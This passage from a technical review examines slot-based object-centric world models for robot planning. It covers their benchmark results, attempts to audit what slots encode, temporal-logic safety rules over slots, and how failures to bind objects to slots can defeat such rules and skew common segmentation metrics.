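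Nam and colleagues compared these predictors on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding solids with questions about what happened, what will happen and what would have happened without a certain object. SlotFormer's predicted slots gave correct answers to 79.4% of all questions and 47.3% of the counterfactual ones. When the team removed the training term that makes the model reconstruct future frames, these scores fell to 44.9% and 11.1%. The same change lowered OCVP's overall score only from 83.1% to 80.1%. Matching future slot vectors was therefore not enough to learn good dynamics, at least for SlotFormer.

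SOLD and Slot-MPC, which both build on OCVP, train on the sum of two errors. The first is the difference between the predicted frame and the real one, and the second is the difference between the predicted slots and the slots that the encoder extracts from the real frame. If the encoder merges a hand and a mug into one slot, a predictor that forecasts the merged slot perfectly has no error on that slot. A low prediction error therefore doesn't show that the slots match objects.

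The systems also differ in how they include the action. Slot-MPC adds an encoding of the action to the slots, while Causal-JEPA treats the action as a separate token alongside them. Nam and colleagues found that the separate token worked better on Push-T. In both designs, the model has to learn which slot responds to the motor commands, because the gripper is not labeled.

### Hiding an object to teach interaction

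A predictor can have access to every slot and still ignore most of them. An object sliding across a table is easy to predict from its own last few positions, so training may produce a model that extrapolates each object separately and fails when two of them collide. Causal-JEPA counters this by hiding objects during training. It takes slots from a frozen encoder, usually VideoSAUR, and removes a chosen object's history except for the earliest frame. At each later time τ the predictor receives only

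z̃_i(τ) = φ(z_i(t₀)) + e(τ)

where φ is a learned linear map of the object's first state and e(τ) encodes the time. The first state remains so that the predictor can tell which object is missing. It then has to reconstruct the hidden history along with the future. For a hidden mug on the bench, the only evidence of its path would be the movements of the gripper and of whatever else it touched.

On CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy from 47.7% to 68.8%. With SAVi as the encoder, accuracy was 41.1% with no slots hidden, 60.2% with two hidden (the best result), and 34.1% with four hidden. Nam and colleagues conclude that the right number of slots to hide depends on how robust the encoder's slots are.

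Nam and colleagues use "causal" in the name to mean predictive dependencies that remain stable when objects are hidden, and they explicitly do not claim to recover true causes. They prove that a predictor that ignores informative neighbours can't reach the lowest possible error on the hidden history. One of the theorem's assumptions is that each slot corresponds to a coherent object, which an audit of slots has to establish.

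### Slots against scene-level models in simulation

Several groups have tested whether agents act better with a world model made of slots. They usually compare it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which compress the whole scene into one latent, and with DINO-WM, which predicts a grid of 196 patch vectors. DINO-WM counts as scene-level here because its vectors correspond to image patches rather than objects.

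*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) trains a robot agent on trajectories that a slot model predicts. Slot-MPC instead plans actions while the robot runs. Given an image of the finished task, it adjusts a sequence of actions by gradient descent until the predicted slots are close to the slots of that image. Both systems were built for simulated robot arms. Nam and colleagues used simulated Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The table gives success rates in percent.

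| System and task | With slots | Best scene-level model | Same system without slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLD, four tasks with a red or reddest target | 89.4 | 84.2 (TD-MPC2) | 55.1 |
| SOLD, four odd-one-out tasks | 74.6 | 33.1 (DreamerV3) | 6.9 |
| Slot-MPC, Button Press | 64 | 64 (DreamerV3) | 62 |
| Slot-MPC, Lever Pull | 52 | 56 (DreamerV3) | 48 |
| Slot-MPC, Stack | 42 | 30 (DreamerV3) | 20 |
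| Slot-MPC, Square | 22 | 0 (DreamerV3, DINO-WM) | 4 |
| Causal-JEPA, Push-T | 88.7 | 91.3 (DINO-WM) | not reported |

Slots helped most in SOLD's odd-one-out tasks, where the robot has to find the object whose colour differs from the rest. The difficulty there is in comparing objects, which is easier when the state is already divided by object. When the robot only had to push or pick up a red block, DreamerV3 did better than SOLD, with 97.1% against 82.8% for pushing and 96.7% against 85.8% for picking.

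Slot-MPC's lead is less certain. Spieler and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task, and on Stack the 95% intervals for Slot-MPC (29% to 56%) and DreamerV3 (19% to 44%) overlap. Much of Slot-MPC's success comes from a policy that imitates expert demonstrations and supplies the planner's first guess. That policy alone solved 36% of the Stack episodes, while planning from a blank first guess solved none. DINO-WM scored zero on all four tasks, but the conditions were harder than in its original tests, which used short stretches of a task. Spieler and colleagues required complete episodes and gave every method only camera images.

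The Push-T experiment separates the effect of slots from that of the predictor. When Nam and colleagues replaced DINO-WM's patches with slots and kept its predictor, planning success fell from 91.3% to 60.7%. A different predictor raised it to 76.0%, and hiding objects during training raised it to 88.7%.

Slots did make planning faster. Causal-JEPA's predictor receives six vectors of 128 numbers, about 1% of DINO-WM's input, and it planned 50 trajectories in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM. Slot-MPC needed 0.42 to 0.48 seconds per planning step, while DINO-WM needed about 145. Slot-MPC is still too slow for a robot arm that replans ten times a second, though that rate may be achievable.

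### STICA on Safety Gym

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent that learns its slots from scratch while it learns to act. A separate learned vector represents the static background, which leaves the slots free for objects. A transformer then predicts the slots, with actions and rewards as additional tokens. The encoder extracts slots in random order, so training reorders them to match the predictions before comparing the two. Nishimoto and Matsubara note that most earlier agents of this type could not handle objects appearing and disappearing, which happens constantly in STICA's first-person views.

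STICA achieved a mean return of 11.9 on eight simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark that gives agents rewards for reaching targets and costs for unsafe behaviour. DreamerV3 achieved 10.2, and TWM, a scene-level transformer model, achieved 8.4. DreamerV3 did better than STICA on PointGoal1, a simpler task with fewer kinds of object, with a return of 19.1 compared with 13.6.

These results are not evidence of safety, despite the benchmark's name, because Nishimoto and Matsubara measured reward but not costs. Their aim was a better world model and agent. The division into slots also accounts for little of the gain. In their ablation on two of the tasks, the object-centric world model alone improved only marginally on TWM. Most of the remaining gain came from changes to the networks that choose and evaluate actions, particularly an attention mechanism that gives more weight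 to the slots it scores as relevant.

### What researchers have checked inside the slots

All of these systems could succeed at their tasks even if their slots were useless to an auditor. A robot whose world model splits a mug across two slots may still stack the mug correctly. The papers often say that slots make a model easier to interpret, but only some test this claim.

Mosbach and colleagues base their claim on pictures that show the agent attending to the robot and the block it has to push, and returning to the red target sphere 15 steps after the sphere was last visible. This is encouraging, but they didn't remove or alter an attended slot to see whether the action changed. The slots also don't quite meet the one-object requirement, because three of them cover different parts of the robot, including the gripper jaws. That might suit a rule about the gripper, provided the readout can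 identify each part.

SOLD also shows how a slot model can fail outside its training data. The encoder first learns from random robot movements, which almost never lift a block. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder after this stage, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstruction. Training the encoder further fixed this, but it can also change what the slots encode, so an auditor would have to recheck the readouts after each update.

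Nishimoto and Matsubara also show attention maps for STICA. The network that estimates future reward attends almost exclusively to the target. That makes sense for an agent trained on reward alone, but it would be worrying in an agent that has to avoid hands. For Causal-JEPA, Nam and colleagues give qualitative examples from PHYRE, a simulated physics puzzle, in which attention concentrates on the objects that matter, and they leave validation against known causal graphs to future work. Spieler and colleagues say slots allow more direct and controllable reasoning about a scene, but their tests measure task success, image quality and planning time.

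*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the test an auditor would want. It trains slot models on seven Procgen games, which are simple two-dimensional video games with randomly generated levels. Early in training, masks from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, restrict each slot to one segmented object. Training then uses the masks less and less often so that the finished encoder works without them. The transition function combines attention between slots with a separate running memory for each slot.

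Dyn-O then trained linear classifiers to read properties from the slots in the game Coinrun, dividing each property into ten ranges. The classifiers found the right range for horizontal position in 91.8% of cases and for vertical position in 94.5%. Randomly initialised features gave 29.3% and 28.3%, so the slots clearly contain information about position. The 97.1% accuracy for area is weaker evidence, because random features already reach 73.3%.

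This tests the third audit requirement, that attributes can be read from a slot, but only coarsely. If the ten ranges were equally wide, each would cover 14 cm of a bench 1.4 m across, while the bench rule needs errors of a few centimetres. The classifiers also read slots from recorded game frames, so the test does not show whether position remains readable in slots that the model has predicted many steps ahead, which the planner needs.

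Dyn-O's binding was weaker than its readability. Its FG-ARI averaged 51 over four games, compared with 33 without SAM2 guidance and 74 for a version that kept the masks at run time. The paper's appendix reports a significant improvement in every game, but its figures for Starpilot are 47 with guidance and 49 without. In Coinrun, where the classifiers succeeded, Dyn-O's FG-ARI was only 27.

Dyn-O's predictions were nevertheless better than those of scene-level models on most measures. One of these, Fréchet video distance, measures how far generated clips depart from real ones. After 20 predicted steps in unfamiliar levels, Dyn-O averaged 361, compared with 693 for DreamerV3 and 538 for the same design using patches. Results differed between games. In Caveflyer, DreamerV3's frames were closer to the real ones on three of the four measures.

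### Slot-JEPA: fixed contents and moving masks

In the systems above, the transition function recomputes every slot's whole vector at every step, so a prediction can change a hand's appearance as easily as its position. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, separate the two. Their model extracts a set of slots from reference frames of the scene and then keeps those slots fixed. Only the masks change over time. The features of patch n at time t are approximately a mixture of the fixed slots:

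z(t, n) ≈ Σ_k m(t, k, n) · s_k

Here s_k is the content of slot k, and m(t, k, n) is the share of patch n that belongs to it at time t. The transition function predicts the next masks from the current masks, the action and earlier transitions selected from memory. The same fixed slots also decode the goal image, so slot 7, for example, refers to the same content in the present, the prediction and the goal, and no matching step is needed.

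Predicting masks also allows a better measure of distance to the goal. If the mug's predicted mask and goal mask don't overlap, a cell-by-cell comparison gives the same error whether they are 10 cm or 60 cm apart. Slot-JEPA uses optimal transport, where the error is proportional to the square of the distance the mask must move across the image, so it is 36 times as large for the 60 cm gap. The method can also create or delete parts of a mask, with a penalty, because objects may be partly out of view.

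Wen and colleagues checked that this cost follows physical progress. Across three camera views, its correlation with the arm's actual distance from the goal pose was between 0.79 and 0.89. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.53 for the patch features of V-JEPA 2.1, the scene-level video model that Slot-JEPA starts from. Slot-JEPA succeeded in 86.1% of 108 robot-arm planning cases. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2%, or 58.3% with Slot-JEPA's type of predictor, even though both V-JEPA 2.1 versions received the target's true position until the arm was within 30 cm.

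On Push-T, Slot-JEPA solved 92% of cases and LeWorldModel 88%. When the block had an unfamiliar shape, they solved 58% and 30%. DINO-WM scored 74% on Push-T in this comparison, well below the 91.3% that Nam and colleagues measured, so success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

Slot-JEPA relies more on real footage than the other control systems do. It learns its slots from real video clips in Kinetics-400 and adapts its predictor to recorded robot trajectories from the DROID dataset. The planar planning tasks are simulated, and the robot-arm tests appear to be as well, since the environment supplies exact target positions.

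The evidence that slots match objects is a set of pictures where the coloured masks stay consistent as objects move and leave the view. Wen and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee a match. A slot may cover several entities, part of one, or background, because the training rewards accurate features rather than physical identity.

Fixed contents probably make similar objects more likely to merge into one slot. Two bare hands have nearly the same features, so both fit the same slot, and their patches may end up in one mask. The centre of that mask could then lie halfway between the hands, the same error that a slot holding a hand and a mug produces. An auditor could avoid this error by measuring from the gripper to the nearest cell of the mask, which works for any number of hands. If the mask also included a mug, the arm would sometimes stop unnecessarily. But if some of the fingers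 ended up in the bench's mask, the measured distance could be too large, and the arm might keep moving.

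## How would a safety specification be attached to a slot?

Written as a formula over slots, the bench rule becomes:

□ ∀i ∀j [ hand(i) ∧ gripper(j) → dist(i, j) ≥ 0.20 ∨ still(j) ]

Here □ means "at every time step", ∀i means "for every slot i", the arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". So at every time step, for every pair of slots, if one slot is a hand and the other is the gripper, either they must be at least 0.20 m apart or the gripper must be still.

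The formula needs three readouts. A class readout identifies which slots are hands and which is the gripper. A position readout gives the distance between them in metres on the bench, not pixels in the image. A speed readout indicates whether the gripper is still, and it needs a threshold because a noisy readout will almost never return exactly zero for a gripper at rest. If an engineer sets the threshold at 1 cm/s, a gripper moving at 0.9 cm/s counts as still and can cross the 20 cm in 22 seconds. An inspector can find this loophole by reading the specification and close it by adding a minimum distance for slow movement.

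### Why the rule covers every slot

A rule can't refer to the hand as "slot 3", because slot attention numbers its slots at random. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) shows that a more orderly numbering would not solve the problem, using the example of identical balls arranged in a square. Turning the square by 90 degrees moves every ball to the next corner but leaves the image unchanged, so an encoder that sees only the image must return the same latents. At some point during the turn, the latents must have jumped from one ball to another, even though the balls moved smoothly.

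This also makes object properties hard to learn from a latent with a fixed order. Mansouri and colleagues tested an earlier method that recovers properties such as position from images. Its score, a correlation with the true values, was close to 1 when the balls could be told apart by colour, but at most 1/k for k balls when they couldn't.

The argument about the square doesn't apply to a tracker, because a tracker uses earlier frames as well as the current one. But its numbering depends on which slot happened to capture each object first, so nobody can write the slot numbers into a rule in advance. A formula over all slots gives the same answer whether the hands occupy slots 2 and 5 or slots 1 and 4. Checking every pair takes little computation, since seven slots have only 42 ordered pairs.

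### Logics for detected objects

Engineers who test self-driving cars already have languages for rules of this kind. Signal Temporal Logic describes quantities that change over time, but it can't directly express requirements on a perception system. In 2018, Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which adds quantifiers over the objects detected in each video frame, along with their attributes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also describe how large regions are and how they overlap.

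For each frame, STPL takes a list of objects, each with an identity number, a class, a confidence and a bounding box. Slots with readouts would supply the same kind of list, so the bench formula could be written in STPL almost unchanged. Only speed needs a workaround, because STPL has no built-in function for it. A rule can store the frame in which it picked out the gripper and compare the gripper's position in that frame with its position later, but this works only if the gripper keeps the same identity number.

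In 2018, an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not assign her a consistent class, so it could not predict her path. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore formalise the requirement that every new object receive a class within one second and keep that class until it disappears.

They checked this formula on six KITTI frames, taken 0.04 seconds apart, using an object detector's output and identity numbers they assigned by hand. Object 2 is labeled a cyclist in frames 0 and 1 and a pedestrian in frame 2, so the formula fails. In the published data, object 2 again changes from a cyclist to a pedestrian between frames 3 and 4, but this time its box moves to where another pedestrian had just been. The detector seems to have missed the cyclist in frame 4, and the number 2 went to the pedestrian instead. The formula fails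 in both cases, so an auditor has to look at the boxes to find out whether the class or the identity was wrong.

Software can check such formulas on recordings or while a system runs. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also found mismatched labels in the KITTI dataset with their offline tool. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built PerceMon, a monitor that checks TQTL rules with spatial operators at run time, and connected it to the driving simulator CARLA. Monitoring arbitrary STPL formulas can take an impractical amount of computation, but a computer can check a restricted form in polynomial time.

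*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, also uses temporal rules, including templates for forbidden contact and cross-contamination. After touching raw food, for example, a robot must not grasp ready-to-eat food until the robot is clean. The usual "until" operator also requires the cleaning to happen eventually, so a robot that stopped without being cleaned would break the rule even if it touched nothing more. *SafeManip* uses a weaker "until" that allows the robot to stay uncleaned if it never grasps ready-to-eat food.

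STPL's simplest formulas assume that the detector always detects objects and that each tracked object has a unique identity number. An auditor who applies them to slots has to establish that both assumptions hold.

### Four ways a correct formula gives the wrong answer

Suppose a hand is 15 cm from the gripper and shares a slot with a box of equal size that is 45 cm from the gripper in the same direction. The centre of the slot's mask is at 30 cm, so the formula returns true while the arm is breaking the rule. A box with only a fifth of the hand's area would be enough, because five parts at 15 cm and one part at 45 cm put the centre at 20 cm.

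Measuring to the nearest cell of the mask would give the correct 15 cm, but only if the class readout still labels the merged slot as a hand. If the readout returns "box", the formula doesn't check the slot's distance at all. A hand can also merge with the gripper. If the shared slot is labeled as the gripper, there is no hand slot left to measure its distance from, possibly while the two are touching.

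Splitting an object across slots does less harm to a distance rule. Suppose one slot holds a hand's fingers, centred 16 cm away, and another holds the palm, centred 24 cm away. If both slots are classified as hands, the formula checks both, and the arm stops because the fingers are too close. A single slot for the whole hand, centred 20 cm away, would not have made the arm stop.

Rules that count objects are more fragile. "At most one person in the cell" means that any two slots that read as people must be the same slot:

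□ ∀i ∀j [ person(i) ∧ person(j) → i = j ]

If one slot holds a person's torso, another holds the legs, and both are classified as people, the rule "at most one person" is violated when only one person is present. The arm then stops unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but not dangerous. The same error is dangerous if the rule requires a second person to be present during a risky task, because one split person would satisfy it. If one slot holds two people, the first rule becomes the dangerous one, because the two would count as one person and satisfy it. SafeManip also has a counting rule, which allows only one object in a microwave until the microwave is empty again.

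An identity swap breaks rules that depend on an object's past. Take "do not touch this part for 60 seconds after heating":

□ ∀i@x [ heated(i) → □ ( τ − x ≤ 60 → ¬touch(gripper, i) ) ]

Here @x stores the time x at which the formula picked out slot i, τ is the current time, ¬ means "not", and heated(i) is true at the moment the heater finishes with the part. Suppose slot 5 holds a steel part just out of the heater, and slot 6 holds an identical cold part. After 20 seconds the slots swap contents. Ten seconds later the gripper picks up the hot part, now in slot 6, and the formula returns true. If the gripper had picked up the cold part, the formula would have reported a violation.

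Rerunning the class readout on every frame doesn't help, because hot and cold steel can look the same to an ordinary camera. The system's only evidence that the part is hot is the heating time it recorded for slot 5. Where identity numbers are unreliable, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest looking instead for an object of the same class whose region overlaps the one recorded earlier. This would work for a hot part that lies still for the whole minute, but not if someone slid the part across the bench.

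When a hand has no slot, the condition "if i is a hand" is false for every slot, so the formula is vacuously true however close the hand is. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, warns more generally that a formally valid plan can fail to be safe in the way the user intended if its assumptions about which objects are available are wrong.

A safety rule over slots should fail when an object it tracks disappears, and whether it does can depend on its wording. In STPL, any comparison that involves an object absent from the current frame counts as false. Suppose a rule follows one particular hand for a second, and the hand's slot disappears during that time. If the rule requires "distance ≥ 0.20", it fails and the arm stops. If it requires "not (distance < 0.20)", which means the same in ordinary arithmetic, it holds and the arm continues.

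Additional rules can detect some missing objects. The gripper is always in view, so the specification can require that some slot is identified as the gripper in every frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise a rule that every new object must also appear in the next two frames, and the KITTI recording violates it. But this rule can't detect a hand that no slot ever captured. Detecting that hand requires a separate source of information, such as a pressure mat in front of the bench. The specification can then require that some slot is identified as a person whenever the mat registers weight.

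### Attaching human concepts to slots

All these formulas use words such as "hand", but a slot is only a vector of numbers. To train a readout, an engineer has to know which labelled object each slot represents. *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations* (2022) uses attention maps to work this out. It selects slots whose map shows exactly one outlined region that isn't too large a part of the image, then matches the centre of that region to a true object, which produced 20,000 labelled slots. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but testing a readout on slots selected this way would make it look more accurate than it is, because slots spread over several separate regions have already been removed. An auditor should therefore ask for the error over all slots.

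The vector can also mix properties that a rule needs separately. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) reports that standard Slot Attention tends to entangle what an object is with its position, size and rotation. A class readout trained on hands reaching in from the front of the bench might therefore fail on a hand that comes from the side. The paper describes a remedy, Invariant Slot Attention, which gives each slot its own coordinate frame and encodes the object's features relative to it. The slot's vector then describes the object largely without its pose, and the frame gives its location, so the bench rule can take the class from the vector and the distance from the frame.

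A readout usually rests on the assumption that each slot contains one object. During training, Hungarian matching pairs each slot with one labelled object, and the readout learns to predict that object's properties. Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, drop this assumption. They describe each image as a list of objects with properties, turn each entry into a vector, and assign it to whichever slot it resembles most. The match between image x and description y is the sum of these best similarities:

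S(x, y) = Σ_n max_k ( slot_k · entry_n )

Training raises the total similarity between objects and their assigned slots for images paired with their own descriptions, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Suppose two hands have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to slot 1, and 0.3 and 0.4 to slot 2. One-to-one matching must assign one hand to slot 2, for a total of at most 1.3. The Neural Slot Interpreter can assign both hands to slot 1, for a total of 1.7.

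Dedhia and Jha tested this by having models find the right description for an image, and the right image for a description, on three synthetic datasets and on COCO photographs. Their method beat one-to-one matching on all four datasets, with a larger lead on the more realistic ones. One-to-one matching also made the slots' masks worse on COCO.

In one COCO photograph, several bowls and a spoon were assigned to a single slot. Dedhia and Jha also report that the method favours categories over individual objects. This is awkward for rules that count or measure, because an auditor could know that a slot contains two hands without knowing where each hand is. The method could still help an auditor find merged slots. If the entries for a hand and a mug both fit slot 1 best, slot 1 probably holds both. The bench rule would also need a position error in centimetres, which retrieval scores don't give.

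*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) learns symbols without labels, and people then interpret them. It starts with slots divided into blocks, each meant to capture one property, such as colour. It then clusters each block's values over many images and gives every cluster a symbol, such as A3. This reduces an object's encoding from 2,048 numbers to at most 16 symbols. A person can look at examples of each symbol, merge duplicates and delete bad ones. They can also swap one symbol for another and see how the redrawn object changes.

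The symbols kept most of the information on CLEVR's rendered solids. A classifier trained on 2,000 encodings predicted object properties with 97.3% accuracy from the symbols, compared with 98.9% from the original continuous slots. With only 20 training encodings, the symbols did better, at 88.6% compared with 79.1%.

The same work tested the symbols on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of solids replace the digits. The solver completed every puzzle when it received the true properties. It completed about 50% with symbols and ten example pictures per digit, and about 61% with slots trained on labels. One misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. If each reading is correct 97% of the time and errors are independent, all the readings in a 30-picture puzzle are correct only 40% of the time. Errors compound in much the same way when a rule has to hold for all slots at every time, and one working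 shift on the bench involves far more than 30 readings.

A symbol also doesn't always correspond to one human concept. People who inspected a classifier built on the symbols found that one symbol stood for red objects and some gray ones. Human corrections improved the puzzle results substantially. Corrections by GPT-4 improved the results when there were few example pictures but made them worse when there were more, because GPT-4 described objects inconsistently. *Neural Concept Binder* depends on good slots and leaves video to future work.

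### What a readable list of objects can reveal

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which have to act through a readable list of objects and their properties. Fixed functions compute relations such as distance and speed from the list, and a decision tree chooses an action from those relations. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. The bench rule would need the same list and relations.

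On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep networks. In Pong, the decision tree showed that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to position its own and largely ignoring the ball. This shortcut works in the normal game because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, and their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. With the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and the deep networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable, so the problem wasn't apparent from them. Removing the opponent from the SCoBots' object list fixed the problem.

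This is good evidence that a list of objects can help people find and correct a fault, but it doesn't show that slots can supply the list. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. They also tested imperfect lists, in which each detection had a 5% chance of going missing and positions had random errors of about 3 pixels. With these lists, agents that used a neural network instead of the decision tree learned as well as with the accurate ones in every game but Kangaroo. An average game score can stay high when objects are occasionally missing, but a safety rule can't check an object that isn't on the list. If a hand has an independent 5% chance of going missing in each frame, there is a 40% chance that the bench rule will fail to check it in at least one of ten frames.

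A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), keeps the same three steps and adds that the part that chooses actions must also be interpretable, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Otherwise people could read the objects without knowing how the agent uses them.

### Reading properties from unfamiliar scenes

A readout that works on its training scenes may fail when someone puts on a blue glove. The cause could be the readout or the slots, and better readout training fixes only the readout. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) examined the slots by training small two-slot models and testing them on scenes outside their training distribution. The standard Slot Attention decoder did not generalise. Its masks compete, so what each slot renders depends on the other slots.

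Decoding each slot independently helped the decoder, but the encoder still needed an extra training term that rewarded it for recovering the right slots from new combinations. Making both changes and replacing the random starting slots with fixed ones helped the model recover the true properties in unfamiliar scenes more accurately. For the bench, this suggests a model trained on hands and screwdrivers separately may not produce clean slots for a hand next to a screwdriver. But the models and scenes were very simple, so the size of the effect on real video is hard to guess.

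Slots can sometimes transfer between datasets. Dedhia and Jha trained a slot encoder on scenes with textured objects, froze it, and used it on plain CLEVR scenes that were not in its training data. A classifier built on these slots performed competitively. However, it sorted whole scenes into classes, which can succeed even if individual positions are wrong.

Misleading training data is a related problem. *Neural Concept Binder* tests a case where gray objects predict the correct class during training but not afterwards. Because gray had its own symbols, people could switch them off, which improved accuracy more than correcting the classifier through further training. If "hand" had become tied to the colour of one company's gloves, an auditor could similarly look for that colour's symbol.

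An audit would need scene changes of known magnitude. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* gives an example in OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot task, where it changes a cube's color from crimson to red, blue or yellow and its size from 20 mm to 12 or 28 mm. For the bench, the changes would include gloves, sleeves, tattoos and unfamiliar tools, and the auditor would report the class and position errors for each change separately.

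### What a verifier would have to bound

Testing readouts on recordings produces error rates, but the kind of proof that guaranteed-safe AI calls for needs bounds for the encoder, the readouts and the dynamics model that always hold within stated conditions.

The verifier has to show that, for every image in some described set, the encoder gives each hand in view exactly one slot. Describing that set is already difficult, because no formula defines all possible images of a hand. Existing neural network verifiers usually prove only that a network's answer doesn't change when the pixels of one particular image change slightly.

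Even this is difficult for slot attention. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives a robustness proof for a simple softmax attention layer. The proof first shows that the highest score in each row stays the highest under every allowed change to the input. It then bounds how much the layer's output can vary and checks that this is too little to change the final answer.

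Slot attention will often fail the first step. In the earlier example with three image patches, the hand patch scored 2 for slot 1 and 0 for slot 2. If the allowed changes can move each score by up to 0.5, the gap stays at 1 or more, so slot 1 still gets the larger share of that patch. The boundary patch scored 1 for both slots, so even a tiny change can determine which slot gets the larger share. Most objects have boundary patches. A verifier would probably have to accept that these patches are uncertain and bound how far they can shift a slot.

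The rescaling step makes nearly empty slots especially sensitive to small changes in their shares. In the earlier slot with shares of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, raising the last share by 0.01 lifts that patch's weight from 0.25 to 0.40. The same rise changes a weight by less than 0.01 in a slot whose shares add up to 1.5. A hand just entering the picture might be held by a nearly empty slot. The uncertainty passes through several rounds of attention and can grow in each. The random starting slots add more uncertainty, so an engineer would have to hold them constant or prove the result for every possible draw.

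There seems to be no published formal verification of a slot encoder as of late 2026.

For the position readout, the verifier needs the largest error r on correctly bound slots and an upper bound R on how far the reading can move when the slot's vector changes by one unit. The class readout needs a margin large enough that the same change can't turn "hand" into "mug".

For the dynamics model, let δ be the largest error in one predicted step, measured against the slots that the encoder would extract from the real next frame. Let L be the most by which one step can stretch a difference between two sets of slots. The prediction starts from the encoder's own slots, so its error is zero at first. Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most δ. After n steps, the position error is at most:

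r + R · δ · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

The formula assumes that L isn't exactly 1 and that predicted and real slots are matched correctly. Suppose r is 3 cm, R · δ is 0.5 cm, and the planner looks eight steps ahead. If L is 1.1, each object's position can be off by 8.7 cm. Since this applies to both the hand and the gripper, the system must enforce a distance of about 37 cm to guarantee 20 cm. If L is 1.5, the required distance rises to about 75 cm, which would rule out most of the bench. A network's true L may be much smaller than the value a verifier can prove, but the arm has to keep the distance calculated from the proven value.

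Researchers who check temporal rules for robots often sample runs rather than check every possible state. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing robots and other agents controlled by foundation models, explains that exhaustive checking is often infeasible in complex physical environments because the number of states grows exponentially and continuous camera input has no manageable symbolic description. *SENTINEL* samples many runs, joins them into a tree and checks the rules on that tree.

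An auditor could check a safety formula on runs predicted by a slot model. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, the violation rate under the conditions sampled is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But this figure covers only violations that the formula can detect, which excludes any involving a hand that has no slot.

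## How often do slots split or merge objects in real video?

Slots fail to match most objects in ordinary internet video. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (Moon, Seong and Heo, 2026) counted an annotated object as matched if any slot's mask had an intersection over union (IoU, the overlap that mBO averages) of at least 0.5 with it. The better of the two models compared matched 30.3% of objects.

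Few papers count how often slots split or merge objects. Most report FG-ARI and mBO, each of which combines splitting, merging and badly fitting masks into a single number. A 16-pixel example shows how much information this loses.

### Opposite errors with the same score

Suppose the 16 pixels belong to four objects of four pixels each. Model A merges the objects in pairs into two slots of eight pixels each. Model B splits every object in half, into eight slots of two pixels each.

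FG-ARI compares pairs of pixels, and 16 pixels form 120 pairs. Let t be the number of pairs that share an object, p the number that share a slot, and b the number that share both. If we shuffled the slot labels at random, about e = p · t / 120 pairs would share both. The index is:

ARI = (b − e) / ((p + t) / 2 − e)

Each object contains six pairs, so t = 24. Model A has p = 56, b = 24 and e = 11.2. Model B has p = 8, b = 8 and e = 1.6. Both models get an ARI of 0.44, or 44 on the scale that papers use.

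Models A and B also have the same mBO. In model A every object fills half of its slot, and in model B every slot fills half of its object, so each object's best IoU is 0.5 in both.

Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, propose two more scores that tell the models apart. Precision asks how many of the pixel pairs in one slot belong to one object. Recall asks how many of the pixel pairs in one object share a slot. With the same correction for chance, the formulas are:

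precision = (b − e) / (p − e)

recall = (b − e) / (t − e)

| | ARI | mBO | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (merges objects) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Model B (splits objects) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Merging objects lowers precision, and splitting them lowers recall. One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the paper's formulas and the caption of its toy example match the table. The ARI is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it penalises both errors alike, although merging is more dangerous for the bench rule.

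When Zimmermann and colleagues trained Slot Attention on CLEVR with far too few slots, the model merged some objects and split others, which lowered both precision and recall. Reporting the two scores takes almost no extra work once a benchmark has true masks, but the 2026 video papers discussed below leave them out of their main results.

### How size, time and background affect the scores

The number of pixel pairs in an object grows with the square of its area, so small objects barely affect FG-ARI. For example, a frame might show a robot arm and a tray of 10,000 pixels each, and a hand of 100 pixels just entering the picture. One slot holds the tray, and another holds both the arm and the hand. FG-ARI is 99.0, so an auditor who saw only that score would think the model was nearly perfect, even though the hand has no slot of its own. The mBO is 67, because it counts the three objects equally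 and the hand's best IoU is about 0.01.

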